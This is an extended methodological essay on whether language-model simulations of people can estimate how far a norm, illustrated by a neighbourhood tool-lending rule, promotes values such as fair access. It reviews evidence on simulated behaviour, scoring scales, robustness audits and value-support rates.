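A laboratory program or a shopping site runs on code, so a simulator trained on enough recorded runs can learn to predict what it will do next. A language model that does this perfectly could still be wrong about how Omar will respond to the three-day rule, which works only if he reads the notice and behaves differently. He might obey, or obey for a fortnight and slip back into his old habits. He might bring the drill back without its battery, or resent the notice and stop lending out his ladder.

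Simulated people can match real people in three ways:

- *Single decisions*: the simulated Omar does what the real Omar does in the same situation.
- *Group averages*: the simulated street returns the same share of tools as the real one, whoever the late borrowers are.
- *Change over time*: after a rule comes in, behaviour on the simulated street moves as far and as fast as it does on the real one.

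Estimating the alignment degree requires the third match, because the degree is an average over paths that unfold while the rule is in force. Suppose neighbours return 60% of tools on time before the notice goes up and 80% in the first week after it. The share then falls steadily, back to 60% in the tenth week. A simulator in which 70% of tools come back on time every week matches the ten-week average exactly, but it wrongly shows the notice permanently raising returns, although the real effect is gone by week ten.

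### Predicting individuals

A *digital twin* is a language model prompted with a real person's data to answer as that person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins built from rich personal data had an average accuracy of 0.748. The measure gives credit for near misses, so random answers scored 0.629, and twins given only a person's demographics scored 0.746. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was about 0.2.

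*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests twins on personality questionnaires and warns that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured any individual's personality. A model that gives everybody a typical score also has a low error, and in many configurations the models did roughly that.

To estimate the alignment degree, we may need to know whether the same neighbours are late every time, though not which neighbours they are. Suppose ten neighbours each borrow a tool once a month and together return 70% of the tools on time, and a proposed norm bars anyone who is late from borrowing again. If the same three people are always late, the norm bars them after one month, and the other seven keep borrowing as before. If each neighbour has a 30% chance of being late each month, the norm bars about three people in the first month and two more in the second, and after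 six months only about one can still borrow. The average return rate before the norm is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

Language models lean towards the second kind of street, because their simulated people resemble one another too closely.

### Predicting averages in experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposed rerunning experiments on simulated participants to see which human behaviours a model reproduces and which it distorts. The largest test of this kind uses survey experiments, in which researchers show groups different messages and compare their answers.

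In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 social science experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants and used the simulated answers to predict each effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. They remained accurate for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85.

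GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation doesn't reveal. A simulator that doubled every effect would correlate perfectly with the real effects, but its figures would mislead neighbours weighing the notice against the trouble of enforcing it.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast the size of each effect directly, without simulating participants. She gave them the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, and used only results that came out after each model's training data ended. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model she tested, answered 862 of them, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and a mean error of 0.098. If 60% of tools come back on time, those errors would be about 2.6 and 4.8 percentage points,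 so a forecast with errors of this size would usually detect a rise from 60% to 70%.

Small errors are easier to achieve when most effects are small, so Vivalt compares the models with a baseline that always predicts no effect. After she removed the noise in the published results, Astra's average squared error was 38% of the baseline's. Five of the six models were also fairly well calibrated, with 75% to 83% of results falling inside their 80% intervals.

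All but two of the studies she collected used some form of randomised design. The two exceptions evaluate real rules: school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid. These are the closest cases to a norm, but the headline figures pool them with 34 other papers, so a low average error is weak evidence that models predict the effects of such rules accurately.

Her results suggest a useful check. A researcher can ask a strong model how many percentage points the notice will add, and compare the answer with the gain on the simulated street. If the model forecasts 5 points and the simulation gives 30, the simulated neighbours are probably too obedient.

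The effects of norms may be harder to predict than the outcome of the average experiment, though. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 published field experiments, but finds that experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas could be much harder. The models' training data may also have included reports of some of these experiments.

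Averages also match well in surveys of values. Sierra and colleagues built their definitions on Schwartz's theory of values. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tested whether language models reproduce the patterns that psychologists find when they apply this theory to people. They told seven models to answer as someone who cares greatly about one of Schwartz's ten values, such as power or tradition. The relations between values matched the human pattern with a score of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

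The make-up of the simulated population mattered more than the size of the model. The best mixture used a model with no value prompt to represent the 53% of people who have no single dominant value. A researcher could use this approach to simulate a street of plausible neighbours, but the data are questionnaire answers, so they don't show how the neighbours would behave after someone puts up a notice.

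### Changing the rules of a game

Laboratory games include rule changes whose outcomes are known, because experimenters have had real people play the same game with and without the rule.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language models to rerun a prisoner's dilemma that people had played on two networks. Each player had about four neighbours on one network, a regular lattice, and between 2 and 16 on the other. The researchers tried nine models on the lattice and kept Llama 4, which came closest to the human average. As in the human game, cooperation fell early and then levelled off.

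The original experiment had a second version in which players got new neighbours every round. The difference between the two versions' average cooperation rates gives the effect of that rule.

| Network | Players | Same neighbours | New neighbours each round | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | People | 36.8% | 29.2% | −7.6 points |
| Lattice | Llama 4 | 29.1% | 23.8% | −5.3 points |
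| Uneven | People | 40.5% | 32.2% | −8.3 points |
| Uneven | Llama 4 | 31.4% | 36.1% | +4.7 points |

On the lattice, the simulated effect has the right sign and about two thirds of the right size. On the uneven network, it has the wrong sign. The reversal comes from the 36.1% in the last row, which is also the simulated average closest to its human counterpart. Checking only that condition would therefore make the simulator look most accurate where it gets the direction of the effect wrong. Some of the reversal may be due to chance, since the published trajectories appear to show a single run.

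The simulated players also varied too little. In the lattice version with new neighbours, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.21 among people and 0.05 among the simulated players.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that, over 100 rounds, people cooperated more when they kept the same opponent, while the models cooperated slightly less. Overall, the models cooperated more than people did. The paper reports no significance tests because the data didn't meet the tests' assumptions.

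*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives the clearest example of a rule that works on people but fails on simulated people. In its public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Each token put in the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping everything. The added rule lets players punish one another after each round by paying one token to remove three from someone else.

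Among people, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. When Teo ran the game on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, the option to punish lowered final contributions in every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Several models punished the players who had contributed the most. If these models simulated the street, adding a fine to the cupboard rule would probably look harmful.

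Teo's results also show that a model can match people on single decisions without matching them over repeated rounds. He asked the largest model how much it would give if the others gave a certain amount. For each extra token from the others, it gave 0.47 to 0.70 of a token more, depending on the settings, which is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 that people who cooperate conditionally give. But over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly for every model size.

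This is one researcher's working draft, and it uses small models from an older family. When a program couldn't read a model's reply about punishment, it counted the reply as no punishment. Larger models behave differently, but not necessarily more like people. Teo cites an experiment in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. Frontier models guessed around 18 and people around 37, because the models reasoned further towards the game-theoretic solution. Vivalt found that stronger models are better at forecasting what people do, but that doesn't mean they act like people when we put them in people's place.

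A simulation can also match people's overall results through different behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment where agents chose between an institution with sanctions and one without, and compares them with people who had played the same game. The best conventional model, Llama 3.3 70B, contributed 18.7 tokens on average against 18.3 for people, and like them it moved almost entirely to the institution with sanctions. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while all the models preferred rewards. Abolishing punishment would take away people's main tool and barely affect the models, so the two would probably no longer match.

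Even among people, the effect of punishment depends on the setting. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of a public goods game with 7,100 people. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss. A simulator could therefore predict the right direction for contributions and the wrong one for welfare, and a test in one setting is weak evidence of its accuracy in another.

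### Compliance and habit

A simulation cannot show what enforcement adds if the simulated people already obey every rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B complied with a regulation in 96% of runs with no fine, so a fine could raise its compliance by at most 4 percentage points. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in every run without a fine and in 84% of runs with a small one. When it learned that a peer had escaped punishment, its compliance under the small fine fell to 52%. Each figure comes from 25 runs. The agents were acting for themselves rather than playing people, so these results only suggest a possible problem for simulations in which models play neighbours.

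Researchers may have to build habit into simulated people. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) simulates 40 commuters who choose when to leave for work on 40 successive days. Without an extra module for "behavioral inertia", the agents made large changes to their departure times after each traffic jam. With the added modules, their arrival times came close to a theoretical benchmark. On the street, agents without such modules might follow the notice perfectly on the first day, when real neighbours would take weeks to remember it.

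Real policies would make a stronger test than games. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes such a test for China's national drug procurement, in which simulated government bodies, companies and hospitals go through several rounds of bidding, with the historical results of those rounds as ground truth. It measures a policy's effect as the difference between two simulated branches that share a history and differ only in the policy. Relative alignment makes the same comparison, but in terms of how well each branch serves a value.

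### Believable agents and accurate ones

Social scientists simulated societies for decades before language models, using *agent-based models* made up of many simple programmed individuals that interact. Critics complained that the modellers made up the rules and rarely checked the results against data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed simulations that replace the simple individuals with language models in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* and found that validation was still poor. Many studies judged the agents by whether people found them believable, and even the most rigorous didn't adequately show *operational validity*, meaning output accurate enough for the model's intended purpose.

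They expect language models to make the problem worse. Nobody can check why a model gave a particular answer, and models tend to exaggerate the stereotypes of the groups they impersonate. A model may also reproduce historical events from its training data when the researcher thinks it is simulating them.

Believability is a particularly weak test of how accurately language models simulate people. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, cite an experiment in which judges talked to a person and a machine and took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. If judges take a model for the person more often than they take the actual person, their finding Omar lifelike is no evidence that he returns drills at the right rate. Taillandier and colleagues call the mistake of treating fluent agents as valid ones the Fluency Fallacy.

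They consider language-model agents very useful for training games, and defensible for exploring hypotheses if the results hold up across random seeds, rewordings and models, and if data could prove the hypotheses wrong. They regard precise estimates of a policy's impact from unconstrained models as unsupported. They warn about "physics washing", where a rigorous simulated environment makes unvalidated agents seem credible. A narrow confidence interval around an alignment degree can have the same effect.

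Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) argue in *Too Human to Model* that language-model agents would make poor models even without technical faults. Their example is the Bass model of how a new product spreads, which needs only two numbers, one for the influence of advertising and one for the influence of people who already have the product. They imagine rebuilding it with a hundred talking agents, where one conversation has to represent a year of contact. The modeller has to script the agents more and more to keep them on topic and get a decision from them, until the result is close to the original rule with a lot of added text. A prompt strong enough to keep a cautious character cautious may also prevent the change in that character that the modeller wants to study.

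Part of this argument doesn't apply to the alignment degree. Zeng and colleagues want models that explain, but the alignment degree is an average, and someone who only needs that could accept an opaque model that predicted it well. Conversation also suits a simulation of days on a street better than one of years. But the point about fixed characters does apply, because a norm works partly by changing habits. If Omar's prompt includes the word "careless", he may stay careless regardless of the notice.

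Defenders can reply that the predictions are good, and that this matters more than how the model arrives at them. Ashokkumar and colleagues' simulated participants did about as well as pooled human forecasters. This was also true on a second set of 15 large studies with 606 effects, though at lower accuracy. Vivalt adds that forecasts need only beat the judgement people would otherwise rely on. This is a strong point, because the neighbours' alternative to a simulation is usually an informal argument.

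It is also compatible with what the critics say, because the two sides are mostly discussing different things. The survey experiments involve one message and one round of answers. Vivalt's models take a detailed protocol and return a number. Some of her questions concern results at later dates, but the models don't simulate people living through the time in between. Estimating the alignment degree requires simulating agents that interact for many steps under a rule, with the right distribution at each step. The evidence on that comes from the games, where the simulations got the effect of a rule backwards several times.

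### A norm that nobody has tried

Suppose the neighbours propose that anyone who returns a tool late must lend the next borrower one of their own tools for a week. If no street has ever had this rule, there is no real outcome to compare with a simulation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also had no real outcome to compare with its simulation of how a market responds if the makers of AI tests keep the questions secret, and it presents its results as hypotheses for others to test.

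A researcher can still check parts of the simulation by comparing it with the street's log for the months before the rule. They can also test extreme versions of the norm where the answer is clear. For example, if the loan in return lasts zero days, the estimate should match the world without the rule, apart from any effect of the notice itself.

The researcher can also test the simulator on other rules, for example by simulating 20 rule changes whose real effects are known and counting how often it predicts the direction of the effect correctly. If it is right in 17 cases, its success rate for rules of that kind is between about 62% and 97%. The uncertainty is larger for the new norm, because nobody knows whether it is similar to those 20 rules. Alsobay and colleagues' 360 settings would allow a harder test, in which the researcher tunes the simulator on some settings and checks whether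 it can predict in which of the other settings punishment helps and in which it hurts.

The model must not have been trained on the answers. Vivalt therefore uses only results that came out after the model's training data ended. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) instead compares how 115 people and four language models judged whether characters had broken rules such as "no vehicles in the park", using both published stories and new ones written to match them. If a model matches people's answers much better on the published stories, it has probably memorized them.

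Another useful check is to replace the language model's decisions with simple rules and run the simulation again. Dave and colleagues did this for the companies, funders and regulators in their market, and had the customers follow fixed rules throughout. If the lending norm beats the plain three-day rule both with neighbours played by the language model and with neighbours who forget at a fixed rate, the result doesn't depend on how well the model imitates people. If the norm wins only with the language-model neighbours, it depends on behaviour that nobody has checked.

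Some uses of simulation don't require accurate frequencies. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a simulation of a large campus gathering that grew to 13,000 agents. Emergency planners used it to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, without treating it as a forecast. The paper recommends starting with scenarios that people can verify, so that they have a reason to trust the rest. On the street, a few hundred simulated months might include one in which Omar keeps a broken hand drill just to lend to people he has kept waiting. The neighbours can add "in working order" to the rule without knowing how likely that is.

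## What the resulting number can and cannot mean

Suppose the neighbours run the whole procedure and the three-day rule gets an alignment degree of 0.2, against 0.1 for the same street without it. They would like to conclude that the rule serves fair access. The conclusion follows if five things are true:

1. The simulated paths resemble what would happen on the street.
2. The scores track fair access.
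3. Averaging the scores makes sense.
4. The horizon covers what matters.
5. The result would survive if the researcher had made arbitrary choices differently, such as describing Omar in a list instead of a paragraph.

The evidence on simulators and simulated people helps show whether the paths are realistic, and the checks on the judge help show whether the scores track the value. The horizon also matters because changing it can reverse a ranking. Averaging can go wrong even if there are no problems with the paths, the scores or the horizon.

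### Averaging the scores

An *ordinal* scale gives only the order of things. A runner who finishes second beat the one who finished third, but the gap could be a second or an hour. On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with temperature in Celsius. If one week was warmer on average than another in Celsius, it was also warmer on average in Fahrenheit. But replacing finishing places with times can change which runner has the best average for the season, even if the order in every race stays the same.

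Comparing two alignment degrees requires at least an interval scale. Suppose norm A leads to two transitions that score +0.6 and −0.2, and norm B to two that score +0.1 and +0.2. We can rescale each score by taking the square root of its absolute value and keeping its sign.

| | Scores | Average | Signed square roots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm A | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.77, −0.45 | 0.16 |
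| Norm B | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.32, 0.45 | 0.38 |

Norm A has the higher average on the original scores, 0.20 to 0.15, but norm B has the higher average after the rescaling, 0.38 to 0.16. Both sets of scores rank the changes in the same order, mark the same changes as improvements, and stay between −1 and 1. If the judge's numbers carry only that information, there is no reason to prefer either set, and so no answer to which norm has the higher average.

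A score of 0.3 from a language-model judge may mean little more than "somewhat better", so equal differences between such scores may not represent equal differences in value. Using a formula doesn't remove this problem. The Gini index is exact, but someone still has to decide whether a fall from 0.33 to 0.23 matters as much as a fall from 0.13 to 0.03. Barez and Torr note that preferences "might not necessarily be additive" and list additive preferences among their simplifications.

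One reply is to get the scores by asking people about trade-offs. Let a tool returned on time score 0.5 and a late one −0.5, and suppose we need a score for a lost tool. Without a rule, 60% of tools come back on time and 40% are late, which averages 0.1. We ask the neighbours to imagine a rule under which nobody is late but some tools get lost, and ask how many lost tools would make it no better than having no rule. If they say 20%, the score $-L$ for a lost tool has to satisfy

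$$0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2L = 0.1$$

so $L = 1.5$, and a lost tool is three times as bad as a late one. That is outside the permitted range, so we divide every score by 1.5 at the end, which doesn't affect any ranking.

Earlier, a judge who gave −1 to a lost tool scored the blocked norm at 0.2 when half of the would-be keepers reported their tools lost. With the neighbours' own trade-off instead, the norm scores 0.1 before the division, the same as no rule.

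We can also check whether the neighbours' answers are consistent. If $L$ is 1.5, they should consider a street with 15% lost tools and no late ones as good as a street with 30% late tools and no lost ones, since both average 0.2. If they would accept only 5% lost tools in place of 30% late ones, no single score for a lost tool fits both answers, and an average can't represent their view.

A person's trade-offs set the scale of their own scores, but they aren't enough to combine scores from several people. Barez and Torr average scores over agents, which gives more influence to anyone who uses large numbers. Scoring a returned tool at 0.5 for everybody removes that advantage, but it assumes that a return matters as much to a neighbour who wants to hang a picture as to Lena, who needs the drill for work.

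Averages also ignore how the harm is spread. The average is the same whether Lena goes without a tool three times or three neighbours each go without once. If the neighbours think the first case is less fair, the written state has to record how often Lena has already gone without, so that the judge can score her third time lower.

The other reply is to claim only rankings that hold under every order-preserving rescaling. For two norms, A and B, with the same number of scored transitions, we list each norm's scores from worst to best and compare the lists position by position. If A's score is at least as high as B's at every position, A's average is at least as high under any such rescaling. If A is ahead at some positions and B at others, one rescaling will put A first and another will put B first. In the table above, A has both the worst score and the best, so the ranking depends on the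 scale.

The simplest claim about the announced rule passes this test. If a loan can only end on time or late, raising on-time returns from 60% to 70% helps whatever the two outcomes score, as long as on time scores higher. Once tools can also get lost, a rule that produces more on-time returns and more lost tools fails the test, and the neighbours need to decide how many on-time returns make up for a lost tool. Repeating the comparison with the square roots of the stored scores takes no new model calls, so there is little reason to leave it out.

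Fewer rescalings are possible when a judge's scores add up along a path. In the earlier example, Omar's three steps scored 0.1, −0.3 and 0.4, and the whole path scored 0.2. Replacing each score with its signed square root would keep the scores in order but break the sum, because the steps would add up to about 0.40 while the path would score about 0.45. If a judge can score changes of every size and the scores always add up, the only rescaling that keeps both the order and the sums is multiplying every score by the same positive number, which never changes a ranking. However, a judge whose scores add up may still weigh things differently from any neighbour.

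### Choices that shouldn't matter

A simulated Omar might return the drill more often if his character is written as a paragraph instead of a table, though we wouldn't expect this of the real Omar. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of language-model players play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. Every player was described as strategic and out to maximise its own payoff, and the description was written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each version 30 times on each of four models.

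With GPT-5.2, players whose character was described in a list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than players whose character was described in prose. The effect of the format was 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2.

In another test, single players faced an opponent that always cooperates, and scored 3 points per round for cooperating and 5 for defecting. GPT-5.2 scored 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose. That is the largest difference possible, so it must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose.

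Other choices mattered less. Describing the moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting, raised cooperation. Changing how the players saw the history of the game usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. In a second simulation, 100 people with fixed opinions about regulating AI posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. Showing each person ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between people on the same side from 54.2% to 56.8%. Changing how many rounds people remembered or how often they were active made no significant difference.

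Ye and colleagues didn't correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, so some of the small effects may be chance, though a shift of 76 points over 30 runs is not. They also didn't measure the effect of a norm. A format that shifts both worlds equally would cancel out of the relative alignment, but a shift that large can also change how much a norm is able to add. If the prose players already cooperate in every round, a rule that encourages cooperation can't add anything, but it could add a great deal for the table players.

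The audit has to run whole paths, because asking the agent model for single decisions under several wordings leaves out the interaction between agents. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a companion study, reports that this interaction can make the sensitivity larger or smaller, depending on the model and on what the researchers changed.

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist for such audits. The researcher states the claim, lists the choices that might affect it, and writes down before seeing any results which alternatives to try and how to decide whether the claim still holds. The researcher then classifies the claim as *robust*, *scope-limited* (it holds only under some real conditions), *implementation-sensitive* (it depends on choices that shouldn't matter) or *inconclusive*. Ye and colleagues leave the sensitivity of the scoring to a later stage of evaluation,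 but an alignment degree consists of scores, so its audit has to include the scorer.

| Choice | What to vary | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same facts about each borrower as prose, list and table | New paths |
| Model | At least three model families as agents and simulator | New paths |
| Scorer | A second judge model, direct comparisons against separate ratings, square roots | New scores for stored paths, none for the square roots |
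| Wording of states | Several paraphrases of each situation | New paths |
| Horizon | Every length up to the longest | None, if the judge scored every step |

Three options each for the prompt, the model and the wording give 27 combinations. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 62 pairs of paths per combination measure the rule's gain to within 0.05. Each pair takes 60 calls, so all 27 combinations take 100,440 calls. Rescoring every path with a second judge would add 33,480. Changing one thing at a time would need only seven combinations, but it could miss interactions like the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where the format mattered enormously in one model and hardly at all in another. Ye and colleagues answer the objection about expense by scaling the audit to the claim, so someone looking for ideas to discuss at a street meeting can do much less than someone advising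 a city.

Suppose part of the audit gives these gains from the notice:

| Borrowers described in | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| A list | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| A table | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The range of the nine figures is a better summary than their average, about 0.07, because equal weights are as arbitrary here as they were for paths. Adding a fourth model similar to model 2 would lower the average without telling us anything about the street. Each figure is uncertain by 0.05 either way, so the −0.03 could come from a true gain of 0.02, and the researcher should run more paths with model 2 before calling the claim implementation-sensitive.

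Some sensitivity is informative. In the social network, Ye and colleagues also varied how many links joined like-minded people at the start. A modest increase raised the share of same-side interactions from 46% to 54%, and they treat this as a fact about when echo chambers form. If the notice works among ten households and fails among fifty, the researcher has learned something about the notice. A ranking that reverses after day five is also a result, and it belongs in the report with both horizons.

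An estimate can pass the audit and still be wrong. If everyone on a simulated street returned everything they borrowed on time, the estimate would be the same under any format, even though real neighbors sometimes return things late.

### What a score of zero can mean

A norm scores 0 if nothing changes under it, whether things stay good or stay bad. The three-day rule would score 0 on a street where it kept fair access perfect. A rule that let only homeowners borrow would also score 0 if it kept fair access at 0.1 forever.

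Comparing each rule with the same street without it repairs much of this. Over ten steps, the possibilities include the following:

| | Start | End with the norm | End without it | Alignment degree | Relative alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects perfect access | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Perfect access that needs no protecting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps access low | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.04 |
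| Low access that nothing would change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

All four alignment degrees are 0, but the relative alignment is positive for the rule that protects perfect access and negative for the rule that keeps access low. The second and fourth rows still tie at 0. The tie is correct as a measure of what the norm contributes, which is nothing in both cases. But neighbours on the fourth street want to know how bad things are and what would help. Comparing their rule with a better one, rather than with no rule, would show what they are missing.

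Harm that a norm did before the simulation starts is harder to detect. If the homeowners-only rule came in last year, access has already fallen to 0.1 when the first path begins. The comparison world can reveal the harm only if access recovers within the horizon after the rule is removed. If the tenants have since bought their own drills and stopped asking, access may not recover in ten days, in which case the rule scores 0 on both measures. Starting the paths from the street as it was before the rule would avoid this, but someone would have to remember it well enough to describe it.

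The end-state measure does separate a good frozen state from a bad one, but 0 has a different meaning there. In the tax society, an equality of 0 means a Gini index of one half, and a fairness of 0 means that half the evaders are in the poorest group. Neither point is special. Montes and Sierra considered baseline norms that score exactly 0 but preferred ones that leave the society as it began, partly because norms that regulate just enough to reach a neutral outcome would be hard to interpret.

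Three grades are therefore worth reporting next to the alignment degree: the grade at the start, at the end with the norm, and at the end without it. A reader can use them to tell the four rows apart and, when the scores cancel along the path, to recover the alignment degree.

### Promotion degrees as inputs

This work would be unnecessary if someone could state how far a norm promotes a value. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) relies on such statements. A decision-maker ranks the values and gives each norm a *support rate* for each value, from −1 if the norm totally demotes it to 1 if the norm totally promotes it. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, then chooses a set of norms that don't conflict or overlap, weighing the values they support, their costs and the number of proposals they represent.

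In their example, an airport must choose its border rules. Letting every passenger cross freely has a support rate of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety. Requiring passengers to register a passport or fill in a form has the opposite rates. If society prefers free movement to safety, they report, the best choice is to let everyone cross and also make either the locals or the visitors fill in a form. That is right only if we ignore the −1s. If we count them, the form loses more in free movement than it gains in safety, so letting everyone cross with no form should score higher.

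The approach can assess up to 1,000 candidate norms in a few seconds, while the simulation needs thousands of calls to assess one. It also suits values that lie in the act itself. Serramia and colleagues give the example of the custom of wearing dark clothes to a funeral, which promotes respect. A judge who compares the mourners before and after they change clothes must already know that dark clothes show respect to score the transition, so the judge could have stated the support rate directly.

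Montes and Sierra object that Serramia and colleagues use the rates as inputs without further justification. They argue that how far a norm supports a value has to be determined from the norm's outcomes. This seems right for a rule like the cupboard's. If a neighbour says that the three-day rule promotes fair access by 0.6, the number is presumably a guess about what people will do once the notice goes up.

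The tax society shows how badly someone could misjudge in advance how far fining evaders promotes fairness, which here means evaders ending up poor. Under the norms tuned for equality, an evader has a 44% chance of being caught and pays an added fine of 61%. Under the norms tuned for fairness, the chance is 45% and the fine is 56%. Although the punishments are almost the same, the first set of norms scores −0.28 on fairness and the second 0.93. The difference comes from the taxes and how the fund is shared out, which apply to everybody.

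In the fairness set, the rule for sharing out the fund gets about as much credit as the rule for catching evaders, 0.45 against 0.46 of a total gain of 1.52. Montes and Sierra also found that adding a norm to part of a set never lowers the score in the set tuned for equality, but sometimes does in the sets tuned for fairness and for both values together. The same norm can therefore raise the score in one combination and lower it in another, so adding up a fixed rate for each norm, as the linear program does, can mislead even when every rate is accurate for the norm on its own.

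Two years later, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020), in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, dropped the support rates, calling them "hard to ascertain". They also found that their earlier method could favour a value merely because many norms support it. The decision-maker now only ranks the values and says which norms promote each one. A norm that promotes the most preferred value then ranks above every norm that doesn't.

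This version could use simulation results. It needs only a yes or no for each norm and value, which the sign of the relative alignment can supply, and a researcher can often be sure of the sign while the size is still very uncertain. But it ignores the size of each gain. If the neighbours rank fair access above safety, a rule that improves access by 0.01 beats a rule that improves safety by 0.5. I doubt the residents of many streets would want that, so anyone who uses the ranking should at least set a minimum gain for a yes.

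### Retelling the tax society

The quickest way to check whether the estimates can be trusted is to try the method on a case where the answer is already known. Montes and Sierra calculated how five sets of norms score on equality and fairness, and published their code. A researcher could describe their tax society in prose, estimate the scores with a language model, and compare the two rankings. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The tax society suits it better than the prisoner's dilemma with taxes, where the norms' scores differed by as little as 0.003.

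Two hundred people are too many for a readable paragraph, so the researcher would first shrink the society to, say, 20 people with 2 evaders, and rerun the original program to get the correct scores for that version. The story should change too, because a model may have seen the paper in training. The citizens could become beekeepers who pool part of their honey, and the evaders could hide their jars. The prompt has to state that the honest keepers always contribute and the evaders always try not to, since the original program assumes this.

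If the rankings disagree, the researcher will want to know why, so it helps to replace one part at a time:

1. The program works out what happens, a model puts each state into prose, and a language-model judge scores the prose. Any error comes from the wording or the judge.
2. The language-model simulator writes what happens, and the original formulas score the amounts of honey it reports. Any error comes from the simulator.
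3. The simulator writes what happens and the judge scores it, as on a real street.

The judge should grade final states and compare pairs of states in separate runs, because the calculated scores apply to end states. On equality, the two sets of norms that compromise between the values score 0.74 and 0.71. Expressed as an alignment degree over ten transitions, that 0.03 gap becomes 0.0015, which the judge's rounding alone would hide.

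Five sets of norms make ten pairs. An estimate that ordered the sets at random would get nine or more pairs right about 4% of the time, so nine out of ten is decent evidence. A harder test draws 20 sets of tax rates, shares, catch probabilities and fines at random, which gives 190 pairs with gaps of many sizes. This shows how large a gap has to be before the estimate reliably gets the order right. If that gap is 0.2 on the end-state scale, the method can't be relied on to choose between norms that differ by 0.05.

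A failure would count heavily against the method unless it came from arithmetic. Language models make arithmetic mistakes, and dividing honey among 20 people takes more arithmetic than lending a drill. If the simulator fails alone but succeeds with a calculator, the failure is only weak evidence about the street.

Success would prove less, because the prompt contains every rule of the beekeepers' society, while the rules of a real street are mostly unwritten. The researcher can get closer to a real street by leaving out a rule. For example, if the prompt specified that cheats sometimes get caught but not how often, the simulator would have to supply the rate, as it must when simulating whether anyone on the street notices that Omar still has the drill.
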